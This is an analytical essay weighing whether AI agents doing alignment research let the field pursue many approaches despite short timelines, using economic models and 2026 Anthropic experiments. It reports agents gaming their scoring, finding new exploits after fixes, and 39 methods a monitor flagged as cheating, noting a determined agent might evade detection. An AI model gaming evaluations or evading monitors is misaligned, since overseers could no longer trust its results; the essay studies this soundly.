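# Does automating alignment research make it affordable to explore many approaches when time is short?

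## Why would short timelines push alignment research towards fewer approaches?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their builders and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than those people. The field is young, and its members still disagree about what the problem is. While powerful AI seemed decades away, that disagreement did little harm, since each school could work at its own pace. Many researchers now hold short timelines, meaning they expect AI that can outdo top human researchers within a few years. Such a deadline is a reason to narrow the research by concentrating people, money and computing power on one or a few approaches. AI systems that do alignment research themselves may weaken that reason, because they supply labour that the field has always lacked. But relying on them may itself be a narrow plan.

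### Framings and methods

A framing defines the alignment problem, splits it into parts and determines what counts as progress. Most people who work on alignment in industry frame the problem as finding and correcting bad behaviour. They train a model, test it, adjust the training if it flatters users or cheats on programming tasks, and test again. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, calls this iterative alignment and estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do it "in some sense". According to the survey, they have to assume that progress will stay fairly smooth, that models won't form hidden goals of their own during training, and that deceiving the testers at the first attempt will be hard.

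Researchers on scalable oversight address a different problem. Once a system is more capable than the people checking it, a low rate of measured misbehaviour may only mean that the checkers cannot see what is wrong. They therefore look for procedures that let a weaker judge accurately assess a stronger system's work. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of the judge. These researchers measure progress by how much the judge's accuracy improves, regardless of the model's scores on behavioural tests.

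A third school wants a theory of agency before anyone builds an agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, made developing such a theory its focus from 2013, under the name Agent Foundations. Its researchers held that nobody could yet say precisely what it means for a machine to have a goal, or to make a good decision in a world that contains the machine itself. Progress here means a definition or a theorem, and the work may not involve any AI model.

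Suppose a new model passes every behavioural test its developers have. Someone doing iterative alignment would count that as success for now. An oversight researcher would ask whether the testers could have noticed a failure. An agent-foundations researcher would ask why anyone expects the good behaviour to survive a large increase in capability, and would see the test results as little evidence that it will.

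A method is a technique that researchers try within one framing. Developers can ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training so that small misdeeds don't lead to large ones (inoculation prompting), alter its internal representations while it runs (steering), or rewrite the rules and examples in its instructions. All three methods change behaviour that researchers can already measure. A laboratory could try a thousand variations on them without leaving that framing, and all of them could fail if the real danger lay in behaviour that nobody can measure. The number of experiments a field runs is therefore a poor measure of how broadly it is exploring.

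### The argument for narrowing

The case for concentrating on a few framings runs as follows:

1. Alignment researchers are few.
2. A framing needs sustained effort before it yields anything usable.
3. The deadline is near.
4. A field that spreads itself over many framings will therefore finish none of them.

Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up under 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and under 1% at one of them. The need for sustained effort is harder to measure, but the history of research fields supports it. In *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay, the philosopher Toby Ord lists foundational research and founding a field among the activities that bring large benefits, but only after years. He concedes that quicker projects would beat most of these over a three-year horizon.

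As a hypothetical example, suppose the field has 300 researchers and each framing needs 200 researcher-years before it produces a technique that a developer could use. In ten years, the field has 3,000 researcher-years, enough to develop fifteen framings. In two years, it has 600, enough for three. If it divides those 600 evenly among ten framings, each gets 60 and none produces a usable technique.

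Concentrating researchers on fewer framings won't make every framing feasible, because some research needs serial time, meaning calendar time that adding people doesn't shorten. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* makes this point about community building and some international agreements, which can't be rushed at the end. It applies equally to a theory in which each result depends on the one before. A framing that needs five years of sequential work can't be finished in two, even if the whole field adopts it. Short timelines therefore reduce the number of framings a field can pursue and favour quick ones over deep ones.

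MIRI, for example, parted ways with its Agent Foundations team in 2024. It tied the decision to the prospect of significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Its leaders considered giving the team a new direction or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. According to MIRI (2024), they did not have enough hope in the programme to keep supporting it, although the institute still sponsored some other alignment research.

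Plans written for short timelines show the same pressure towards fewer approaches. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, drafted one in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). It is for a company that expects to build AI able to replace a top researcher by 2027 and will accept no more than three months' delay. The plan assumes no major breakthrough in interpretability or scalable oversight and relies on improved versions of existing tools, especially monitoring what models write as they reason. It aims to safely reach the first AI that greatly speeds up research, then have that AI do the alignment work that people had no time for. Hobbhahn presents this as a minimum and says that a better plan would choose defences whose failures are uncorrelated.

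The weakest step in the argument for narrowing is the assumption that an unfinished research programme is worth nothing. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if capable AI researchers are coming, people can hand them incomplete programmes to continue, and that a programme humans have partly clarified is easier to hand over than one nobody has begun. On this view, even work with no hope of practical use for decades, especially agent foundations, deserves effort now. One reader replied that an hour spent on deep theory is an hour taken from work on existing systems, and guessed that short timelines cut the value of the theory about tenfold. The reader gave no calculation for that figure, but theory does take time from other work. The reader also warned that a flawed programme might entrench bad ideas in the AI that inherits it.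 Both sides assume that some research will be automated, so the value of unfinished work depends on how good the automated researchers turn out to be.

### The argument for hedging

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, recommended the opposite policy. Nobody knows the design or the objectives of future AI systems, Krakovna argued, so research teams should work from different assumptions. Some of the work will prove useless, but a varied portfolio makes it more likely that somebody is right. Krakovna sorted the assumptions along several dimensions, including how closely future systems will resemble present ones, whether to specify a concept such as harm directly or have the machine learn it from data, and whether a safe system would be a single agent or many separately trained parts. Krakovna judged a research avenue by whether it helped to cover the space of reasonable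 assumptions. MIRI's work met this standard because it rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring, but MIRI dropped that work seven years later.

A portfolio of approaches protects against a wrong framing only if it includes more than one framing. Suppose five framings each have an independent 20% chance of capturing the real problem. Backing all five gives about a 67% chance that at least one is right. Backing five methods within a single framing gives at most a 20% chance of success, because all five depend on that framing being right.

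Krakovna's essay did not mention a deadline. By 2026 the hedging argument included short timelines as a reason in themselves to diversify across uncorrelated bets. Philanthropic money for AI safety was growing quickly, and as money becomes plentiful, a funder's main risk shifts from backing the wrong project to overlooking the right one because it does not fit the usual criteria. A field that will get only one attempt also has little chance to discover that its favourite model of the problem was mistaken and start again. The bets have to be based on different views of the problem, since many projects can still share one worldview.

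This is a better response to a shortage of money than to a shortage of people. A grant made this winter will not produce experienced researchers, or a mature theory, by next winter. If labour limits the field, a funder can accept everything Krakovna wrote about uncertainty and still find that the field has too few researchers to pursue ten framings.

### How near the deadline looks

The most prominent recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives very short timelines. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, on 10 November 2026. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world if it couldn't have both. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better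 than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence was a report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Their simpler extrapolations now predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028.

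In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts METR's findings after at first largely endorsing them. Anthropic probably also increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up without any help from AI labour. In informal polls, Anthropic staff had reported working up to twelve times faster with AI, but Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would imply, implausibly, that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When an OpenAI survey asked researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models, their answers implied a gain of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli adds that evidence about automating AI research says little about AI that outdoes experts in every other field. The doubts about computing power and staff polls weaken the case for short timelines, but this last point does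 not, because the milestone that matters for alignment research is a machine that outdoes researchers.

Ord is even more cautious, with a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world and an 80% interval of three to 100 years. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord still thought such AI was likely a decade away. Both statements predate METR's report. But forecasters change their minds quickly, which supports Ord's main advice to plan for a wide range of dates.

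A planner who prepares for a range of dates can still give some dates more weight than others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from the difference that resources would make in it, and a planner needs both. Delaney leans towards planning for dates somewhat earlier than the median, partly because people who prepared for a short timeline can switch to longer plans more easily than the reverse. Ord agrees that giving early dates some extra weight is wise, but suspects that the AI safety community may already be betting on them rather than hedging. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he says that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than that, and equally bad if it fails when events take longer. A field that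 abandoned every slow framing would have a plan that fails when events take longer.

### The automated alignment researcher

In these forecasts, the arrival of AI systems that can do research sets the deadline. The same systems, or slightly weaker ones that come earlier, could work on alignment. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help.

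In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued that people could aim for a minimal viable product (MVP) for alignment, meaning a system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. Leike considered this a smaller goal than solving alignment for every future system, which people might never do. Leike argued that the field had more good ideas than people to pursue them, and that automation would let an organisation turn computing power, and so money, into progress. Leike also expected that judging a proposal would often be easier than thinking of one, but acknowledged that such a system might accelerate AI in general more than it accelerated alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "alignment MVP" for AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts, a standard that an automated alignment researcher may fall well short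 of.

In July 2023, OpenAI adopted the goal of building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It assigned the work to its Superalignment team, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to the team at OpenAI, but recorded a team for automated alignment research at Google DeepMind. It also listed "make AI solve it" as an approach that most of the industry funds. In 2026, researchers began to report results from agents that ran alignment experiments themselves.

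Two claims about such agents now need testing. The first is that automation makes it feasible to explore many approaches, because if agents can supply the missing researcher-years, a field with two years left could pursue ten approaches instead of three and would lose much of its reason to narrow. The second is that automation is itself a form of narrowing, because the approaches a field hands to automated researchers all depend on those researchers being trustworthy and on people being able to judge their work.

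## How many approaches are worth pursuing when each becomes cheaper?

If automated researchers make each framing cheaper, the number worth pursuing depends on how quickly the returns from adding framings shrink and on which part of the cost falls. Economists worked out much of the answer decades ago while studying weapons and industrial research. A small model shows the main idea, using illustrative numbers that nobody has measured for alignment.

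### A rule for adding framings

Suppose each framing has the same probability p of leading to a usable solution, independent of whether the others succeed. One success is worth V, and further successes add nothing. Each framing costs c, whether or not it works. The deadline leaves time for only one round of research, so researchers have to start all their framings together.

The chance that n framings all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The nth framing matters only if it succeeds and the other n − 1 fail, so its expected contribution is

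p · V · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The field should keep adding framings as long as the benefit of adding another is at least its cost, c. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) derived the same rule for engineering problems with many possible solutions. His example was Thomas Edison, who is said to have tested 1,600 filament materials before finding one that worked.

Suppose p is 0.1 and V is 100. The first framing adds 10 in expected value, the second 9, the third 8.1 and the fourth 7.29. If each framing costs 8, the field should stop at three, which gives it a 27% chance of at least one success. If each costs 1, it should continue through the twenty-second, which adds 1.09. Trying all 22 raises the chance of at least one success to 90%. Total spending falls slightly, from 24 to 22, while the number of framings rises about sevenfold.

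A larger prize has a similar effect. If V were 1,000, twenty-four framings would be worth pursuing even at a cost of 8 each. Anyone who thinks the survival of humanity depends on alignment would set V far higher, and the rule would then favour pursuing many framings at almost any cost. But a shortage of researchers stops such a person from funding everything. When a field has this shortage, it is useful to calculate how many framings a fixed amount of labour can cover.

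### When judgement stays expensive

Pursuing a framing takes at least two kinds of work. Execution includes writing code, running experiments and analysing the output. Human judgement includes deciding what the framing implies, which experiments bear on it and whether a result means what it seems to mean. Suppose that each accounts for 4 of the original 8, and that AI reduces only the 4 for execution.

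| What becomes cheaper | Cost per framing | Framings worth starting together | Chance of at least one success | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 3 | 27% | 3.1 |
| Execution, eightfold | 4.5 | 8 | 57% | 21.0 |
| Execution, until it is free | 4 | 9 | 61% | 25.3 |
| Execution and judgement, eightfold | 1 | 22 | 90% | 68.2 |

The number of framings worth pursuing rises from three to eight when execution takes an eighth of the resources, but only to nine when it takes none, because each framing still needs resources that automating execution doesn't save. Once execution takes few resources, automating it further makes little difference.

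A fixed labour supply makes the limit tighter. The earlier field had 600 researcher-years, enough for three framings at 200 each. If half of the 200 is judgement, cutting execution labour to an eighth means each framing needs 112.5 researcher-years, and the field can cover five. If execution needed no labour, it could cover six. If judgement and execution labour both fell to an eighth, it could cover twenty-four.

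Exploring even six framings depends on people who used to run experiments being able to judge research instead. In the model, three framings need 12 units of judgement and nine need 36. If only a few people can judge alignment research well, and nobody can train more before the deadline, the field may have no more than the original 12 units. It would then stay at three framings even if execution required no resources.

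Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, the cost of automating work falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the work remains tied to human capacity. They argue that as measurable work becomes nearly free, growth comes to depend on how much people can check and take responsibility for.

However, the split between execution and judgement may be too strict, because it assumes that every framing needs a fixed amount of judgement no matter how many experiments accompany it. Perhaps abundant experiments could make up for some of the missing judgement, for instance by settling a question that an expert would otherwise have to weigh. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, presents a model that can be used to estimate how much this would help. The model treats research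 as many complementary tasks, with a parameter for how badly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and their typical value is near the one at which progress follows a harmonic mean of the tasks, an average dominated by low values.

With that value, if machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely productive at their existing tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do just half of those machine tasks, leaving the rest to equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Much larger gains require AI to take over work that people now do. An infinitely productive AI that took over a quarter of the human tasks would make progress four times as fast, and one that took over 90% could make it up to 225 times as fast.

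For a framing that is half execution and half judgement, Jones's formula gives a fourfold gain when execution becomes free, while fixed proportions would give only a twofold gain. If fourfold progress per unit of spending cuts the cost of a framing from 8 to 2, sixteen framings become worth starting, compared with nine under fixed proportions. It is therefore worth knowing how far experiments can replace judgement in alignment. This may differ between framings, because experiments can settle less about a theorem about agency than about a training method.

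### Parallel research

At the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, the economist Richard Nelson studied whether to pursue one line of research or several. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) found that the case for parallel projects is clearest when planners want a large technical advance, are very unsure which design is best, and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

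In a 1961 article on parallel R&D, Nelson used the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) reconstructs in detail in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Testing then shows whether the design is good (a 40% chance) or poor. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several prototypes at once and develop the best.

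With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. Building two lowers these to $88 million and 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%, which cuts expected development costs by $12 million. A third raises the expected total cost to about $91 million and shortens the expected time to 46.5 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, building three is best.

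If prototypes in Nelson's example cost one-eighth as much and everything else stayed the same, the best number to build would rise from three to seven. In the alignment model, the number rises from three to twenty-two. The increase is much smaller in Nelson's example because each prototype already has a 40% chance of being good, so a few are usually enough. When research gets cheaper, the number of approaches worth trying grows most if each one is unlikely to succeed. That may well be true of alignment framings, given how little their supporters agree on.

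Nelson's argument also depends on how much the cheap early stage reveals. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends parallel work if early effort can greatly reduce the uncertainty. The Air Force learns a good deal about an aircraft from a test flight. A pilot study in alignment would have to show which framing deserved a full programme, but a study on today's models might not show this if the feared failures appear only in more capable ones.

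Scherer pointed out that Nelson's comparison left out the option of building one prototype at a time and stopping at the first good design. With up to three attempts, this sequential plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans. But it takes 65.7 months, about 19 months longer than testing three prototypes in parallel. Testing three in parallel costs about $10 million more, so it is the better choice if each month of delay costs more than roughly $540,000.

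The atomic bomb project is an example of parallel research by a government with money and an urgent deadline. By Scherer's account, US authorities began by backing five ways of making the bomb's nuclear material, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four into production. The apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were one of the two favourites in December 1941, but the technique proved intractable and the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later. If the project had narrowed to centrifuges at the end of 1941, it would have lost that time.

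In this case the deadline encouraged planners to try more methods, because in wartime they could command more labour and materials for each additional one. In alignment, people use a deadline to argue for trying fewer approaches. Automation would bring alignment researchers closer to the wartime planners' position, at least for the tasks that agents can do.

### Searching one option at a time

Without a deadline, a field could try one framing and pay for another only if the first fails. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved this problem for options that differ in cost, prospects and duration. Each option is modeled as a closed box that costs money to open and contains an unknown reward. When the search ends, the searcher keeps the best reward found.

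The solution gives each box a reservation value, z, which is the certain reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The searcher opens boxes in descending order of z and stops when the best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box. Each z depends only on that box's own properties, so the searcher doesn't have to compare every possible order.

For a project that pays V with probability p and nothing otherwise, and with no discounting for time, indifference means that the cost equals the expected improvement on z:

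c = p(V − z), so z = V − c/p

A framing with p = 0.1, V = 100 and a cost of 8 has a reservation value of 20. Since this is above zero, a patient field would keep trying such framings until one succeeded, whereas a field that had to start them all together would start only three. The patient field can try more because it never starts a framing after an earlier one has worked.

If the supply of equally good framings is unlimited, patient search has an expected gain of 20 after costs, compared with 3.1 for the single round. At a cost of 1, the gains are 90 and 68. A deadline that allows only one round therefore destroys about 85% of the value of research when research is expensive, but only about a quarter when it is cheap. This is a strong reason to expect automation to weaken the case for narrowing, but a much weaker one if judgement stays expensive. If execution is free and judgement still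 costs 4, the gains are 60 and 25, so the deadline destroys more than half of the value.

Framings that are unlikely to succeed gain the most from lower costs. For a framing with p = 0.05, the formula gives a value of −60 at a cost of 8 and 80 at a cost of 1, so the lower cost turns a framing that was not worth trying into a good prospect. If only execution becomes eight times cheaper, the value rises only to 10. (Weitzman states the short formula only for projects whose expected reward exceeds their cost. The full definition gives −3 instead of −60, but the decision is the same.)

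A deadline makes long shots harder to justify. Suppose the field has ten framings with p = 0.1 and an unlimited number with p = 0.05, and must start all its work at once. At a cost of 1 per framing, it should back all ten of the better framings and eleven long shots. At 4.5, it should back eight of the better framings and no long shots. If execution were free, the eight would rise only to nine. Expensive judgement therefore limits both how many framings a field explores and which kind.

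Weitzman's example shows how a deadline can change which approach to try first. A firm can develop a reliable technology that saves it either 55 or 100, with equal chances, or a risky one that saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The reliable technology is cheaper and quicker to develop and has a much higher expected value. Yet if the firm can develop both, it should start with the risky one, because it can stop if that succeeds and turn to the reliable one if it fails. If it can develop only one, it should choose the reliable technology. Weitzman notes that a binding time limit works somewhat like a cap on the number of options that can be tried, and moves the best policy towards safer ones.

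*A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that time limits can also make Weitzman's rule fail badly. In one version of its example, two boxes each have a 1% chance of paying 100. One pays 1 otherwise and can be opened only in the first round, while the other pays nothing otherwise but can also be opened in the second. Both cost slightly less than 1 to open, and the longer-lived box has a slightly higher reservation value. Following Weitzman's rule means opening the longer-lived box first and losing the chance to open the other. The expected gain after costs is about 0.01, compared with 1 from opening the expiring box.

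Qin and colleagues offer a simple alternative that guarantees at least half of the best achievable result. It selects a set of boxes that can all be opened before they expire, opens them in a fixed order and accepts the first reward above a set threshold. The best strategy is harder to find when rewards and costs also change over time. *Pandora's Box Problem Over Time* (2024) describes a general version in which finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Research planners can use Weitzman's values to rank options roughly, but they also need to know which options they will lose by waiting.

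Most deadlines allow more than one round of trials, but not an unlimited number. In simulations of research with a 1% success rate per trial, Scherer's 2011 paper found that spreading trials over two rounds was substantially more profitable than running them all at once, while third and fourth rounds added little. In one case, the best single-round plan ran 108 trials and had a 66% chance of success. The best two-round plan allowed for 174 trials and had an 83% chance, but took an average of 1.42 years instead of one. The simulations left out learning, but as Scherer pointed out in 1966, failures in one round can also help researchers choose better approaches for the next. If agents shorten each round enough to fit two before the deadline, their speed could matter as much as their price.

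### What the model assumes

In the alignment model, a solution either succeeds or fails, and a second success adds no value. Real solutions differ in quality, and developers may want several safeguards in case one fails. Scherer simulated research projects as random throws at a dartboard with 100 possible payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. Hitting the same payoff twice earned nothing extra. At $4,000 a throw or less, it was best to make at least 100 throws. The best number fell to 50 at $6,000 and 20 at $8,000, though Scherer warned that luck made the results at higher costs erratic. Lower costs therefore still favour trying more approaches when the value of a solution varies widely.

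Four other assumptions could do more damage to the case for breadth:

1. **The cost falls equally for every framing.** If AI cheapens some framings much more than others, it may draw the field towards those. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect uneven benefits across science, with larger ones in data-rich biology than in physics, where informative anomalies are rare, and larger ones for designing things than for finding questions.
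2. **People can recognise success.** If a failed framing can pass for a solution, each extra framing also brings another chance of adopting a failure.
3. **There is enough time.** A lower price does not by itself shorten the serial time that a framing needs.
4. **Failures are independent.** If one fault can defeat every framing, adding more framings cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that the fault is absent.

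Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the framings share a fault that defeats them, and that each framing still has a 10% chance of success overall. At a cost of 1 each, the number worth starting falls from twenty-two to fifteen, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 90% to 63%. That chance can't exceed 70%, however many framings are started.

Approaches can share faults because the same people direct them, as well as because they address the same problem. Scherer observed in 1966 that when one organisation runs several approaches, they tend to stay within the fairly narrow range its professional leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which protect a returning warhead by absorbing heat. An AI company that runs twenty-two lines of alignment research with copies of one model, under one research head, could easily have far fewer than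 twenty-two independent chances of success.

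## What have automated alignment researchers achieved, and at what cost?

The model above used invented prices, but two experiments Anthropic published in 2026 provide some real ones. In both, AI agents used hill-climbing, which means improving a measured score by repeated trial. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it, and used the resulting score to decide what to try next.

Hill-climbing needs an outcome-gradable task, meaning one whose success can be judged by an agreed score. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues argued in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that handing such well-specified problems to agents would free people to spend their time on vaguer, riskier bets that need human judgement.

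### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen and colleagues worked on the weak-to-strong problem, which comes from research on scalable oversight. Researchers can't yet test how people would supervise a system more capable than themselves, so they use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the future system. The small model, or teacher, labels training examples, often wrongly, and the larger model, or student, learns from those labels. At worst, the student only reproduces the teacher's mistakes, and at best, it draws on what it already knows and performs as well as if every label had been correct. The problem is how to get the student close to that best case.

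The score is called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75.

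The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the student four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better. To set a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace, a shared forum and code store, and access to a server that scored its predictions. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, because agents without one soon settled on similar ideas. They prescribed no workflow, because fixed steps had made the agents perform worse in earlier trials. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and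 model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

The human baseline may have cost almost as much as the agents. In a later experiment, Anthropic's researchers paid people $150 an hour for alignment research. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not including computing. The agents scored about four times as high for similar money. However, the two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked about seven times as many hours. Nobody knows what a human team would have achieved with 800 hours and the same freedom.

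Many of the agents' successes came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One fairly simple method reached 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them in smaller steps. Another reached 0.78 by estimating how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, combining this with the student's initial predictions, and training on the corrected labels. The researchers report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising the solutions would have, so on this problem automation saved some of the thinking as well as the programming.

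### Trying the methods elsewhere

The 0.97 should be discounted somewhat because the agents could request scores as often as they liked, which let the test data guide their search. A method found this way may owe part of its score to quirks of that data.

Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' ideas to mathematics and programming tasks. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, the agents' best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about double the human baseline for programming. The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

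Wen and colleagues also tried one idea at production scale, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. In Anthropic's shorter account, this idea is the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it was the label-correcting idea, whose PGR of 0.78 was not the highest. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of extracting the large model's opinions was too crude, and one trial of one idea is not conclusive. So far, the experiment has produced a large gain on small models but no demonstrated gain on a commercial model.

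The agents also sometimes gamed the score in ways none of the authors had predicted. When the authors changed the set-up to prevent this, the agents found new ways to game it. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries, and that people still need to inspect both results and methods.

### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, moved from one problem to ten. They chose common kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already measure with public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or scenarios:

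- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- obeying instructions hidden in material that the model is processing (prompt injection)
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support (hallucination)
- social bias
- privacy violations
- exploiting a flawed measure of the goal (reward hacking)
- concealing uncertainty

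Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey prepared by other agents. Every method had to train an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters in about 30 minutes on one GPU, a chip used to train AI models. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method itself. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

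For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 40%, 25% and 10% of three gaps scores about 22%, while one that closes 40%, 25% and 0% scores zero.

Scores rose on all ten failures. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap, and the best one for sycophancy about 26%. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gains would hold elsewhere:

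- **A benchmark the agents had never seen.** The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.
- **Larger models.** The gains survived on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **An open-ended audit.** In Petri, an auditing tool, one AI invents situations that might provoke bad behaviour and another grades the response. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

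These tests make the August results more convincing than April's, but those results depended on the agents having to satisfy several benchmarks at once. In a separate run, a team tried to improve only one prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Larger runs on jailbreaks also produced almost no average gain on benchmarks outside the score. If people choose too narrow a score, agents can spend days improving it without making the model safer.

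The agents may also have searched for longer than was useful. Chen and colleagues audited methods from several points in the ranking for two failures, deception and prompt injection, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The middle method was slightly better than the winner on deception and nearly as good on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that eight audited methods are too few to establish a pattern, but the leading scores overstate how far the best methods differ from ordinary ones.

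Some of the safety gains came with a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But the tests were small, and a method could lose roughly 11 points on one of them and still pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues have since retitled the study and softened its conclusion to say that general capability is "largely" preserved.

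A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. Only one of these ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none was among the methods reported as best. The paper warns that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might succeed more often.

### Agents and experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten failures. These participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Chen and colleagues turned every idea into a working method and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

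The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability checks. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

The contest was unequal. The human researchers had to write a complete method without testing it and could not revise it after seeing its score. The agents could learn from every failure, and their result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues warn that choosing the highest of so many noisy scores biases the result upwards.

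The size of that bias depends on the noise. Suppose every method is equally good and random error moves each score by about 3 points (one standard deviation, with errors following a bell curve). The best of 150 scores would be about 8 points too high on average. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, would be about 3 points too high. The agents would seem to win by about 5 points even though their methods were no better. The tests on unseen benchmarks show that the agents' methods do work, but the exact margin over the human ideas means little.

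Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human idea and another 30 without one. The two groups performed about equally well, which suggests that people's ideas for methods added little once agents were searching. Both groups had access to the same published research, so the agents still depended on earlier human work. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

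### Larger models and a Claude checkpoint

Experiments on small models are cheap, but developers need methods that work on large ones. In two further runs, twelve agents spent a week training open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, as scored by Petri audits. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one. Reducing one behaviour seldom made another much worse. The agents also found methods with far lower scores, but most of those failed the study's checks because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

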